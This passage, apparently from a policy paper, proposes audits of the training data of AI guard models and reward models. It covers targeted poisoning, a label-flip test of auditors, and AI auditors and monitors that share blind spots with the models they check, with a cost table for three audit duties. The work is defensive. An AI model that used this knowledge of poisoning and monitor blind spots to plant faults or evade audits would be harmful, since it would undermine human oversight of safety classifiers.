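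A company might become careless after an audit finds nothing. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites a proof that some attacks on a single kind of input are impossible to defend against. In the running example, the corrupted data all concern one kind of request. An audit report is less likely to make a company careless if it makes a narrow claim and states which kinds of planted fault the search found. Treutlein and colleagues set a good example by limiting their conclusion to overt saboteurs. The EU code similarly requires signatories to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold.

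Some of the data is too dangerous to share freely. A chemical-weapons classifier may be trained on detailed harmful answers, and each copy sent to an outside auditor is one more that someone could steal. Under the EU code, outside model evaluators are already expected to have suitable security, and developers may give some of them access on company premises. Training-data auditors could work the same way.

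An outsider can also test the audit without reading the data. The outsider picks examples by number and subject code, and company staff who don't take part in the review flip the labels on those examples in a copy of the data. The outsider then counts how many of the flipped labels the reviewers catch, and can compare hashes to confirm that the reviewers' copy differs from the real data only in those labels. This is weaker than a full independent review because the company's staff still judge the content.

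AI auditors may share the faults of the models that wrote the data. NIST gives a similar warning about systems for detecting harmful interactions, which may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government employees have AI models from several companies check one another's work, and a developer can do the same. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, so people still need to check some of the examples on which all the models agree.

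### Three levels of duty

The checks in an audit differ enough in reliability and the time they take that one rule for all of them would be a mistake. The table assumes a guard model with 33,000 training examples, one hour per training run and one minute per human decision.

| Duty | Cost | What it detects | What it misses | Classifiers that warrant it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records and access control | Some engineering, then extra approvals | Unauthorised changes, and the source of a bad example once someone finds it | Errors already present when the data arrived | All |
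| Relabelling and full review | About 210 hours of human decisions, plus model use | Wrong labels, whether accidental or planted | Correctly labelled examples that teach a false pattern | Guard models against severe harm or with very many users, and reward models for widely used chatbots |
| Attribution with retraining | About 40 hours of computing, 30 hours of reading and specialist staff | Examples behind a known failure, even if their labels are correct | Failures that nobody has noticed | Any classifier with a serious unexplained failure, and those against mass-casualty weapons as a rehearsal |

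The relabelling figure is based on people settling 38% of the labels, as they did for GuardZoo. The attribution figure includes about four hours for compressed DataInf scores, 15 training runs for the retraining test and 20 for planted faults. A slower method or a larger model would raise this figure. The reading time is based on a list of about 1,700 suspect examples. A minute may be too short for a difficult chemistry question.

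On these assumptions, attribution takes less staff time than relabelling. The main reasons not to require it everywhere are that its accuracy is uncertain and that it requires a failure that is already known.

Record-keeping is the easiest duty to justify, because both of the other duties depend on it. Even a small company that trains on a public data set can store a copy, compute its hash and note the version. These records may be enough for a guard model that removes insults from a hobby forum. The EU could bring such records and checks into its code of practice with a small clarification that the check for tampering includes the training data of guard models and reward models.

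Relabelling is harder to justify for reward models because their data sets are often larger and people disagree more about which answer is better. At the same rate of disputes, relabelling 100,000 preference pairs would take about 630 hours of human decisions. A developer could fully relabel the pairs that concern safety and read a random sample of the rest. The developer should do this before using the reward model to train a chatbot.

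Repeating an audit after each update takes much less work than the first one. If a developer adds 500 examples a week, relabelling them would take people about three hours. The developer also has to train on the combined data and repeat the tests of the classifier itself.
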